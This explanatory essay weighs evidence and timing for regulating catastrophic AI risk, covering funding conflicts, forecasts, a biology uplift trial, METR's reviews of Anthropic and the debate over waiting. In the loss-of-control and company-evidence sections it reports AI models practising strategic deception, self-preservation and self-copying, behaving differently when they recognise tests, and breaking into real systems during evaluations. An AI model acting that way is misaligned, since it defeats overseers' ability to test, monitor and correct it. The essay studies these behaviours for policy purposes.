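The people best placed to judge whether research has influenced policy also tend to have a stake in the answer. Researchers need grants, funders like to see results, and politicians look more responsible when experts support them. Outsiders can't check Muehlhauser's claim that measures such as chip export controls owe much to people working behind the scenes. Carol Weiss, a sociologist who studied how officials use research, pointed out in 1979 that they often use it to support positions they already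 hold. Weiss thought research also gradually changed how officials understood a problem, until nobody remembered where the ideas came from. This slower kind of influence may matter most, but it is very hard to trace.

### Who pays for the research

A few donors pay for much of the research on catastrophic AI risk. The largest has been Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. It has funded GovAI and many of the field's fellowships and think-tank programmes. In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, funded mainly by Open Philanthropy, was paying the salaries of AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics told Politico that the network drew Washington's attention to speculative disasters and away from present harms such as bias. They also said the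 licensing rules some of its members favoured would help the leading AI companies, which had ties to the funder. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. In December 2023 Politico reported that the RAND Corporation had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, and that RAND staff had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI.

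Horizon replies that its funders have no say in who becomes a fellow or where fellows work. OpenAI was still purely a non-profit when it received the grant. Defenders also point out that technology companies lobby the same offices with far more money, and that until recently hardly anyone else would pay for work on these risks.

These are fair answers to the charge that a donor dictates conclusions, but a donor can also shape a field by choosing whom to fund. If most of the people studying a question already agree that it is urgent, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Still, a funder's interests do not determine what the research will find. The US Air Force paid for much of the early work on nuclear strategy at RAND, and some of the theorists it supported later recommended limits on weapons.

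Industry funding raises a different worry, because a company may gain directly from a particular result. Tobacco manufacturers funded research organisations that kept calling for more studies, which made settled science look unsettled. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla argued that technology companies, like tobacco companies, used academic funding to improve their image and influence which questions researchers asked. The case for working with AI companies anyway is that they know the most about their own models. Bommasani and colleagues accept this and therefore recommend that independent evaluators check what companies report.

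AI has already had one small scandal of this kind. OpenAI paid the research group Epoch AI to create FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems for testing models, and had access to most of the problems. Epoch's contract barred it from revealing the funding until December 2024, when OpenAI announced an impressive score for its o3 model. Some mathematicians who had written problems learned of OpenAI's role only then. Epoch apologised for the late disclosure and said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. Epoch also said it would keep a separate set hidden to check the results. Bommasani and colleagues cite the episode as a reason to set norms for outside testing. They propose that evaluators disclose who pays them and what they may not reveal.

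METR takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it accepts free access to their models. Relying on that access still gives companies some power over their critics. Many developers' terms of service prohibit certain kinds of safety research, so a tester who finds an embarrassing flaw can lose the account needed to study it. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for legal protection against such bans.

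## Why is it hard to know which rules would work?

Even a researcher with secure funding and no ties to industry would struggle to show that a particular rule makes an AI catastrophe less likely. Road safety officials can compare deaths before and after a seat-belt law, but no AI catastrophe has happened, and regulators could learn very little from a run of years without one. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 1% a year and a new law halves it. Ten years without a catastrophe would then be 95% likely with the law and 90% likely without it. It would take nearly 600 years without a catastrophe for that record to be 20 times as likely with the law as without it.

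Researchers have not agreed on what counts as a catastrophe. The first version of Anthropic's safety framework gave as examples thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage "directly caused" by a model. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, objected that the company offered no rigorous grounds for these numbers. The definition also left out indirect harm, such as a war that follows from an AI arms race, and harm from several models that are each safe on their own.

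### Forecasts of catastrophe

Without a record, estimates of the risk rest on judgement. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 experts on various threats and 89 superforecasters debated their estimates for several months. The results, published in 2023, showed that the debate had hardly narrowed the gap between the two groups. In 2024 the institute published a smaller study, in which 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics discussed their disagreement over eight weeks, with much the same outcome.

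| What they estimated | Median of the more worried group | Median of the less worried group |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction by 2100 (tournament) | 3% (AI experts) | 0.38% (superforecasters) |
| AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 (tournament) | 12% (AI experts) | 2.1% (superforecasters) |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (2024 study) | 20% (worried group) | 0.12% (sceptics) |

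AI researchers also disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in late 2023, and the median answer was a 5% chance of extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on how the question was worded, put the chance at 10% or more.

Based on the 2024 study's figures, a rule that cut the risk by a tenth would lower the worried group's estimate by two percentage points and the sceptics' estimate by about a hundredth of a point. The worried group would accept almost any downside to get such a rule, and the sceptics hardly any. Neither estimate helps determine whether a given rule would cut the risk by a tenth.

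A forecasting study that the institute published in 2025 comes closer to what a regulator needs, because it covered safeguards. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. That rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems, and fell back to about 0.4% if governments also made DNA suppliers screen their orders and companies protected their models against misuse. These forecasts are fairly strong support for the two measures. But nobody has observed either one stopping an attack, so the 0.4% rests on guesses about both the size of the danger and how much the measures would reduce it.

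Forecasters' record on AI so far does not show which of them to trust. In the tournament, superforecasters gave AI about a 2% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it about 9%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that score in July 2025. Across all the questions that had come due, the institute found that the two groups were about equally accurate, and that the people with the best short-term record did not lean towards either high or low estimates of extinction risk. Specialists who follow the companies closely are also sometimes surprised. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, whereas METR's estimate for Anthropic that autumn was about twice the earlier pace.

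Waiting for events to settle the argument may not work either. Participants in the 2024 study looked for questions whose answers would be known within the next few years and would change their minds. The best one they found was whether evaluators would find AI able to copy itself and evade shutdown, and they expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap.

### A trial with 153 beginners

An experiment can replace some of this guesswork if the question is narrow enough. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work relevant to biological weapons. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly chose 77 to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well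 as the internet. The other 76 had the internet without AI. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, everyone worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The models ran without the filters that companies normally use to block dangerous requests.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The groups did not differ significantly on any single task either, though more of the AI group grew cells (69% against 55%). The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% range 0.74 to 2.6).

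AI could still have helped, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The main result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the completion rate by three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. By the usual formula, a trial with the same kind of statistical test would need roughly 500 participants for an 80% chance of detecting a doubled completion rate. The organisers had planned for much higher success. The subject experts and superforecasters who predicted the results also expected more, forecasting that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the others would finish. They overestimated how much AI would help with laboratory work, whereas the tournament's forecasters had underestimated AI's ability at mathematics.

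The trial is still useful to regulators. The same models did very well on written virology tests, so a high score on such a test is weak evidence that a beginner could do the work with the model's help. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that much of what they lacked was practical skill that is hard to teach in text. The pooled estimate also makes a very large effect from those models unlikely.

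The trial provides much less evidence about later models. Participants using AI often failed to assemble DNA because the models gave them wrong sequences and reagents, and Hong and colleagues point out that newer systems built for biology make far fewer such errors. They warn against treating their result as a worst case. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and did not test trained people or teams.

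The results appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session, and by December the newest model in the trial was more than 15 months old. Any single trial will therefore be a poor basis for either a restriction or an exemption. Running the same tasks every year, with more people, would at least show whether the help models give is growing. This would be expensive, but most of the design problems were already solved for this trial.

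### The evidence for loss of control

Loss of control is harder still to study by experiment. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could let an AI system escape human control, such as strategic deception, self-preservation and the ability to copy itself. Three of the reviewers independently rated whether each study measured what it was supposed to, covered the whole property, and produced a result that would carry over to real use.

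A review of 19 studies rated loss of control "weakly plausible". The label means that some evidence points that way but has serious weaknesses, and it is not a probability. Strategic deception had the broadest support, while the two studies on self-copying had opposite results. None of the 19 studies scored well on whether its results would carry over to real use, because the test settings were too artificial.

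The ratings depend a good deal on how strict the rater is. For situational awareness, roughly a model's knowledge of what it is and its circumstances, the verdict was "highly implausible" under strict scoring and possibly "weakly plausible" under generous scoring. The lead author works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, and the reviewers admit that the studies were probably tilted towards striking results. Both would tend to make the verdict more alarming, so the lukewarm verdict is more credible. But it covers only models available up to mid-2025, so it leaves out the Hugging Face break-in.

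Responsible research may never produce better evidence about the most dangerous properties of AI models. Nobody should, for example, release a model onto the open internet to see whether it can spread and resist removal. Tests that are safe to run may also mislead. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and a model that behaves well when it detects a test could behave differently in real use. Uuk and colleagues conclude that regulators should not apply one standard of proof to every risk. A risk that is hard to study safely will look less well supported than an equally dangerous one that is easy to study.

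### Evidence inside the companies

Some of the missing evidence exists, but only the developers have it. Chan and Huamani (2026) observe in an Associated Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that the public learns about the technology and its risks mainly from AI companies. METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic give an unusually clear view of what the public doesn't see.

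In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the company's evidence was too weak to establish it. Anthropic had relied on a small survey of its staff and counted a missing answer as a "no". METR based its agreement on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

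A second review, in October, covered misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but removed nothing. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough and less because of Anthropic's safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples left out of the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from that version.

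In November METR published an assessment based on much deeper access. Its staff had spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research accounted for most of the speed-up. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), reports that the redactions covered estimates of progress in algorithms and details of what might slow the work down.

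Readers can check the benchmark scores that remain, but these support very different conclusions. METR's estimates of how much Anthropic's progress had sped up ranged from a factor of 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how it analysed the scores.

Anthropic's safety framework has a threshold at the point where AI speeds up research progress by a factor of two. In August the company said in its public report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version called a speed-up above two plausible, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.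 On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. For about three months, anyone who relied on the public report had a more confident statement than the company's own analysis supported.

Anthropic says it redacted the details because they could help other developers go faster. This is a serious argument, since safety rules are meant partly to prevent a faster race. It is also convenient for the company, and it is used to withhold the evidence that matters most. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of an earlier jump in the abilities of Anthropic's models, quotes the company as saying that its most direct evidence on the cause was also the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly".

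But a regulator could read such evidence in confidence. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report. Legislators could then read it without competitors seeing it, provided nobody leaked it.

Access that a company grants voluntarily has other limits. Midway through METR's work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not, because METR has too few staff, has social ties to the companies and depends on permission that Anthropic can withdraw. Gyges is comparing METR with a bank supervisor, and by that standard the criticism is right.

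Even so, the access has been worth having. Without it, nobody outside the company would know that the public and private versions of the August report differed. It also helped Anthropic learn about its own models. The company had searched about 141,000 records of model activity for cases in which a model broke into real systems during tests, and had found three. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff preparing material for METR discovered a set of records the search had missed, which contained a fourth case.

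Heavy redaction is also avoidable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. According to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic began in October to give six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk team, and Anthropic cannot veto the risk analysis they publish.

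### What experts think of the instruments

When nobody can measure what a rule does, researchers have to ask experts. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) describes a Delphi study for the RAND Corporation. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their views after seeing how the group responded. In January and February 2025, 24 US experts on AI technology and policy judged 11 categories of measures in three rounds.

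The panel was uncertain whether most categories of policy were desirable or feasible, and it grew more sceptical about feasibility as the rounds went on. It considered incentives to find and disclose risks, along with voluntary safety standards, the most promising categories. It considered mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors the least promising. The panel also thought the federal government unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years.

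The ratings here reflected feasibility as well as effectiveness, so a low rating does not mean that the experts thought a measure would fail to reduce the risk if a government adopted it. The panel answered in the first weeks of a new administration that had just revoked President Biden's executive order on AI. A mandatory audit might work very well and still have no chance in Congress. Legislators should be especially careful with the feasibility part of the result, because they decide what is feasible. If they drop a measure because experts expect them to, the forecast comes true whether or not the measure was a good one.

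The panel also had only 24 experts. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points for a result of 50%. All of the experts were based in the United States, although the EU had already made some of the least favoured measures law. They answered before California passed SB 53, the Hugging Face break-in happened, and METR's reviews showed how much a voluntary arrangement can leave out. A new panel might well rate mandatory audits higher. The advice to look to the states and to industry has held up better, since California and New York have passed laws and Congress has not.

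### How much evidence should a government demand?

Researchers disagree about what governments should do while the evidence is this poor. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, a 2025 article in *Science*, argues that evidence should inform AI policy and that policy should in turn help produce evidence faster. Rishi Bommasani and his 19 co-authors, who include the three leaders of the California Report, want governments to encourage testing before release, make companies say more about their safety practices, monitor harm after release and protect outside researchers. They worry, in part, that legislators will otherwise respond to hype.

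Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, accept that evidence is indispensable but worry that people can use demands for it to delay regulation, as tobacco and oil companies did. In AI, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has published an article titled *Base AI policy on evidence, not existential angst*. Casper and colleagues add that the available evidence is a skewed sample of the dangers, because researchers study what they can measure and what companies let them see. A high standard of proof therefore leads governments to neglect the risks that are hardest to study. The review by Uuk and colleagues and the redactions at Anthropic both support this point.

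Tobacco companies called for more evidence to delay regulation, but an industry can ask in bad faith and still be right that a particular rule has little evidence to support it. Anyone who dismisses every such request as a delaying tactic has no way to reject a bad rule.

In practice the two camps recommend much the same things. Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for regulation that would produce evidence, including registering models, reporting incidents, independent risk assessment and protection for whistleblowers. Most of these would fit easily among the *Science* article's proposals. They also overlap with the disclosure incentives that RAND's panel liked best, although the panel wanted less compulsion. Casper and colleagues argue that rules about process, such as a duty to document and report test results, need less evidence to justify them than rules that limit what a developer may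 build or release. This seems right, because an unnecessary reporting duty wastes some staff time, while an unnecessary ban could keep a useful medicine from people who need it.

The remaining disagreement is about what to do if the evidence stays thin even after companies disclose what they have. For loss of control, waiting may not help. Requiring a realistic demonstration before any restriction means asking for an experiment that nobody should run. But governments that restrict AI without one still need a way to tell useful restrictions from harmful ones, and forecasts that differ by a factor of more than 100 do not provide it.

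## When is it too early to regulate, and when is it too late?

A government that waits will usually learn more about a technology, but by then the technology may be much harder to control. David Collingridge, a British researcher on technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new and easy to change, nobody knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it. Once the harms are apparent, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted by Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). By then companies have invested heavily and customers depend on the product, so both resist change.

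A related difficulty, which lawyers call the pacing problem, is that legal institutions cannot keep up with technological change. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) argues that this problem makes Collingridge's dilemma worse. Many risks of generative AI became apparent only after companies had put their systems into wide use.

Bengio and colleagues describe a similar problem, the evidence dilemma, in which policymakers risk either acting on weak evidence or waiting too long. It differs from Collingridge's dilemma in two ways. Collingridge argues that acting late makes a technology very difficult to control, but with a catastrophic risk, the harm may already have happened by then. Bengio and colleagues are also concerned about rules becoming entrenched, as well as technologies.

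Collingridge thought control was still possible. He advised societies to keep several technical options open, prefer decisions whose mistakes are easy to find and correct, and avoid depending on a few very large, specialised installations. Frontier AI is developing in the opposite direction, with a handful of developers investing hundreds of billions of dollars in data centres. His advice can also help in judging early laws, because some are much easier to correct than others.

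*Social Control of Technological Risks* compares the dilemma with about forty years of experience and finds that regulators often escaped it. They let millions of dirty cars onto the road but were able to clean them up later because the chemistry of exhaust fumes is well understood even when the engine is new. They could not reliably calculate the risks of nuclear power and aviation, but they could build in several layers of protection because a fairly small number of competent organisations ran the systems. The article estimates that Chernobyl, probably close to the worst possible nuclear accident, will eventually cause about 4,000 cancer deaths. By comparison, pollution from American coal power stations killed about 13,200 people in 2010 alone.

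The article finds that regulators have struggled most with newly discovered kinds of harm, risks that depend on how people respond to a technology, and broad, loosely defined capabilities. General-purpose AI has all three problems, though, like nuclear power, it has few builders. The article also qualifies its success stories by noting that regulation can safely lag behind a technology only if the damage is neither sudden nor irreversible.

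### The case for waiting

Two of the most careful arguments for waiting come from people who think AI could be extremely dangerous. One is by Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and worked with METR on the idea of responsible scaling policies. The other is by Dean Ball, a policy analyst who was the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Ball puts the chance of superintelligence (AI far beyond human abilities) within 20 years at 80–90%, according to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him in September 2025.

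Karnofsky and Ball both start from how little anyone knows. In 2023 Karnofsky wrote that people still understood very little about the situations in which decisions on AI would matter most, and that most kinds of government involvement made him nervous. Ball gave Wiblin the example of open models, which anyone can download and run. Restricting them might prevent some misuse, but if a few AI companies became overwhelmingly powerful, open models might be the best protection against those companies. Ball also said open models could turn out to be terrible, and thought it was too early to tell.

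Governments also find it hard to drop rules that no longer make sense. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, points out that every change to a law means a new political battle. Even creating an agency is hard to reverse, because it gives particular people powers that others must fight to remove. Ball calls the problem path dependency and fears that early rules could "bring about the world that we do not want". Karnofsky also worried in 2023 that governments mostly saw AI as a competition to win, so involving them might speed up the race.

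Waiting makes sense only if the evidence arrives before the damage. Ball defended that assumption in *The Timing of AI Regulation* (2024), an essay against California's SB 1047. He argued that anyone who thinks waiting would be irresponsible has to believe three things at once:

1. Models will leap from doing little harm to being able to cause a catastrophe.
2. Those models will be out of control, because a developer publishes them or guards them badly, or because a malicious group builds its own.
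3. Governments will remain indifferent while this happens, probably over 6 to 18 months.

Ball found the leap quite believable. The damage from a cyberattack depends more on the target than on the attacker's skill, so a model that learned to find valuable, poorly defended systems could suddenly become very dangerous. He thought uncontrolled models were less likely, because companies with investors and employees would not knowingly publish a model capable of mass harm, and developers that keep their models private can watch for abuse. He was most confident that governments would react. The US government had taken control of much of daily life within weeks during the pandemic, and he thought it could seize the AI companies' computers under the Defense Production Act, which gives it emergency powers over industry.

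Even an unlikely combination can matter when the harm is catastrophic. Suppose the leap has a 50% chance of happening, loss of control 40% and government indifference 25%. If the three are independent, the chance of all of them is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 5%. The combined chance is probably higher, because a sudden leap leaves governments less time to notice.

### How their views have changed

Ball supported SB 53 in 2025, partly because he was impressed by reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (2026), he accepted that companies had begun to automate their own AI research. He thought this might only make progress much faster, or might produce superintelligence within months to a couple of years of serious automation.

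Ball still opposed government safety standards because he expected officials to design them badly and probably make security worse. But he wanted independent experts to check whether companies did what they claimed, and he expected the time for such checks to come within a year or two. Companies now have to disclose their safety policies, but no one verifies that they follow them. Ball compared this to Walmart publishing its accounts in a world without auditors.

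By December 2024, Karnofsky thought that solid answers about some risks might be out of reach until systems that clearly posed them existed, and that mature risk management could take decades to develop, as it had in other industries. He therefore recommended rough early measures that people could revise, such as a law that requires audits but leaves the details to companies, or a public institute that can publish advice but not enforce it.

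Anthropic revised an early rule of its own, its safety framework. The 2023 version implied that the company would have to protect its most capable future models from state-backed hackers. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, came to believe that it could not do this in time without pausing development, possibly for years, and that a pause by Anthropic alone would probably be counterproductive. Early in 2026 the company replaced the framework with a more flexible one, and Karnofsky led the work. A legislature could hardly have changed course so quickly, which supports his point about governments. But the company dropped the original commitment before it could constrain the company, and anyone who thinks that commitment was right will see this as a danger of flexible rules.

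Both men now have a stake in the answer. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, and Ball announced in June 2026 that he was joining OpenAI. These ties are a reason to check their arguments carefully, although Ball's main case for delaying regulation appeared two years before he took the job.

### The case against waiting

Regulators could clean up car exhaust late because the air recovers, but some harms from AI would be permanent. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, cannot recall the copies, and nobody can recall an engineered virus once it has spread widely. A government that waits for experience to prove that such harms are real may not act until after a catastrophe.

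Laws and institutions also take years to build. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but could not fine developers of general-purpose models until more than five years later. Transformer, an online publication about AI policy, warned in 2024 that if governments waited for a model to show dangerous capabilities, and legislation then took another 24 months, the law might come too late. It recommended that governments set up a legal framework early but leave out the exact danger thresholds, because nobody yet knew enough to write them.

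Some dangers may arise before a company releases a model. OpenAI was still evaluating the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so a rule that applied only on release would have missed them. Ball's 2024 essay mostly considered models that outsiders could misuse or download. By June 2026, according to Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, he expected developers to make more and more of the most consequential decisions before any public release, when such rules would not yet apply. This greatly weakens his earlier case, because a government cannot react to a danger it has no way of detecting.

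Political opposition may also grow during the wait. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that the benefits of a new technology usually go quickly to identifiable companies and customers, while the harms come later and fall on everyone. But it also finds that supporters of environmental controls often lost the first round or two and won later, as the evidence improved and the controls became cheaper. Supporters of regulation can therefore sometimes recover from losing an early vote, provided nothing irreversible happens in the meantime.

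Some researchers want governments to halt dangerous AI development now. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes stopping dangerous advances until development can continue without catastrophic risk, while keeping today's safe applications available. If the institute's premises are right, governments would gain almost nothing by waiting. Nobody could learn from a failure that caused extinction, and if making superintelligence safe takes decades, another two years of evidence will not change whether a halt is needed. Countries would also need a long time to negotiate a halt, so they would have to start before they were sure they needed one.

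Karnofsky shares much of this alarm. In 2023 he wrote that the world would pause if it were up to him. But he now thinks a global pause that year would have been worse than a later one triggered by dangerous capabilities, because researchers would have lost the chance to study more capable models and the pause would have done almost nothing to reduce catastrophic risk. This objection weakens as models become more dangerous.

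In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky also doubts that a halt is achievable, because too many of those involved want to race. He may be right, but it doesn't follow that a halt would be a mistake if countries agreed to one.

### Does the warning come in time?

Events in 2026 partly tested Ball's claim that governments would react, and supported it. According to Cognitive Revolution, the US government imposed export controls on frontier models with about 90 minutes' notice.

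But he had also hoped that waiting would let legislators write a better bill, based on evidence and aimed at the most likely risks. Congress had not passed one by December. The government relied instead on the June executive order's voluntary testing, whose details are classified. Ball objected that leaving such decisions to a few officials who know little about frontier AI makes policy brittle. A government that waits for an obvious danger may still act quickly, but it will probably use whatever emergency powers it already has. An earlier law could at least have settled who decides and what evidence they need. Dario Amodei notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Congress can take several years to act.

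AI progress has also sped up since Ball wrote about a window of 6 to 18 months. In February 2026 he estimated that new models had once come every six to nine months and now came every three to four. Even on his cautious view of automated research, the gap between models could shrink to one or two months. A legislature that spent 18 months on a bill would see two or three new models at the old pace, about five at the newer pace, and at least nine with a gap of two months or less.

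METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before also suggests that governments have less time. For example, a danger that would once have taken two years to grow from its first signs to a catastrophe would take one year at twice the pace. California took about 15 months to go from the veto of SB 1047 to the day SB 53 took effect, which is quick for legislation. A law on that schedule would have come in time at the old pace but too late at the new one.

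This comparison is rough, since METR's estimate is uncertain and covers only one company. Improvements in programming also do not bring every danger closer at the same rate. AI could help governments work faster too. Ball told Wiblin that young officials already use it to draft statutes, though he expects government as a whole to adopt it slowly.

A warning can also be too unclear to act on. More than nine months after Anthropic added its 2025 safeguards against weapons misuse, Karnofsky wrote that the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. He expects companies to remain for a long time in this "grey zone", where they can show neither that a risk is low nor that it is high. Even governments that care about the risk might then do nothing for years, because the evidence would support either decision.

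So far the warning about cyberattacks has come before any catastrophe, as Ball predicted. There is less reason to rely on a warning about dangers from automated AI research, because the first signs would appear inside a company, which might not recognise or disclose them.

### A simple model of timing

A short calculation brings these disagreements together. Suppose that a government can adopt a rule now or wait for a fixed period, perhaps two years, after which it will know whether the danger is real and how to deal with it. The choice depends on five quantities:

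- *c* is the cost of having the rule in force during the wait.
- *a* is the chance that the rule is well aimed.
- *k* is the extra cost of lock-in if the rule is badly aimed and the government cannot easily get rid of it.
- *p* is the chance that the danger is real.
- *L* is the harm that a real danger would cause during the wait if nothing stopped it.

The model assumes that a well-aimed rule prevents all of the harm and a badly aimed one prevents none. The expected benefit of acting early is then *p* × *a* × *L*, and the expected cost is *c* + (1 − *a*) × *k*. Acting early pays if

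*p* × *a* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *a*) × *k*.

Suppose *p* is 0.05, *L* is $1,000 billion, *c* is $5 billion and *k* is $30 billion. If the rule has a 50% chance of being well aimed, the expected benefit is $25 billion and the expected cost is 5 + 15 = $20 billion, so the government should act. If the chance is 40%, the benefit is $20 billion and the cost is 5 + 18 = $23 billion, so it should wait. Few experts could say with any confidence whether a new rule's chance of being well aimed was 40% or 50%.

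Rearranging the formula gives the lowest chance of good aim at which acting early breaks even:

*a* = (*c* + *k*) / (*p* × *L* + *k*).

| Assumptions | Chance of good aim needed to break even |
|---|---|
| As in the example | 44% |
| The danger has a 1% chance of being real | 88% |
| The danger has a 20% chance of being real | 15% |
| The government can drop a bad rule at no cost (*k* = 0) | 10% |
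| Lock-in costs 100 instead of 30 | 70% |

People who disagree about the danger can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same rule without either making a mistake. Someone who puts the danger at 0.1% should reject even a perfectly aimed rule, because it would save 1 on average and cost 5, while someone who puts it at 50% needs only a 7% chance that the rule is well aimed to support it. A halt costs far more than a reporting rule. If *c* were 200, even someone who puts the danger at 50% would need about a 43% chance that the halt was well aimed.

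Lock-in matters about as much as the size of the danger, and legislators have more control over lock-in. A rule that is easy to repeal can be worth trying even if it will probably fail. This helps explain why Karnofsky and Ball, who both worry about lock-in, accept some transparency rules and light oversight. An expiry date would reduce *k* only if legislators were willing to let the rule lapse.

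The model's biggest simplification is its assumption that waiting resolves all the uncertainty. If Karnofsky's grey zone lasts, the government will face the same choice two years later, with more capable AI systems. The model also ignores that some rules, such as a duty to report incidents, produce evidence while they are in force, so acting early may be the quickest way to learn. And a badly aimed rule could increase the danger, not just waste money.

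The model also leaves out any growth in the harm from delay. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that the harms of delay often multiply, because a failure in one system can spread to others connected to it. The burdens of acting early, such as extra safeguards after a worrying test, often simply add up. This is a good argument for small precautions that a regulator can lift, but a weaker one for large rules, because later laws and agencies may build on an early mistake and make it more harmful every year.

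If faster progress doubles the chance of serious harm during the wait, *p* rises from 0.05 to 0.1 in the model. A rule with a 40% chance of good aim, which was not worth adopting before, now has an expected benefit of 40 against a cost of 23. But rules also go out of date sooner when the technology changes faster. If that cut the chance of good aim to 25%, the benefit would be 25 and the cost 27.5, and waiting would still be better. Evidence that AI is accelerating therefore strengthens the case for acting early only if legislators can write rules that stay well aimed as the technology changes.

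### Does evidence come with time or with use?

Economists have studied the related question of how quickly a society should adopt a promising technology that may turn out to be dangerous. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model a society that learns about the danger over time and in which some sectors cannot easily go back to the old technology after a disaster. They found that adoption should generally start slowly and speed up later. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly, because society has more to lose while it is still unsure how dangerous the technology is.

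Joshua Gans reached a more permissive conclusion in *How Learning about Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, a working paper from the same year. If regulators learn about harms mainly by watching people use AI, slow adoption also delays that learning. This generally favours faster adoption, especially if society can withdraw the technology later.

The disagreement comes from different assumptions about how people learn of harm and whether they can undo it. Gans's assumptions suit much ordinary cybercrime, where attacks leave traces, defenders can repair flaws and a company can withdraw access to its model. Acemoglu and Lensman's assumptions suit an engineered pandemic better, because people would learn from the worst outcome too late to prevent it.

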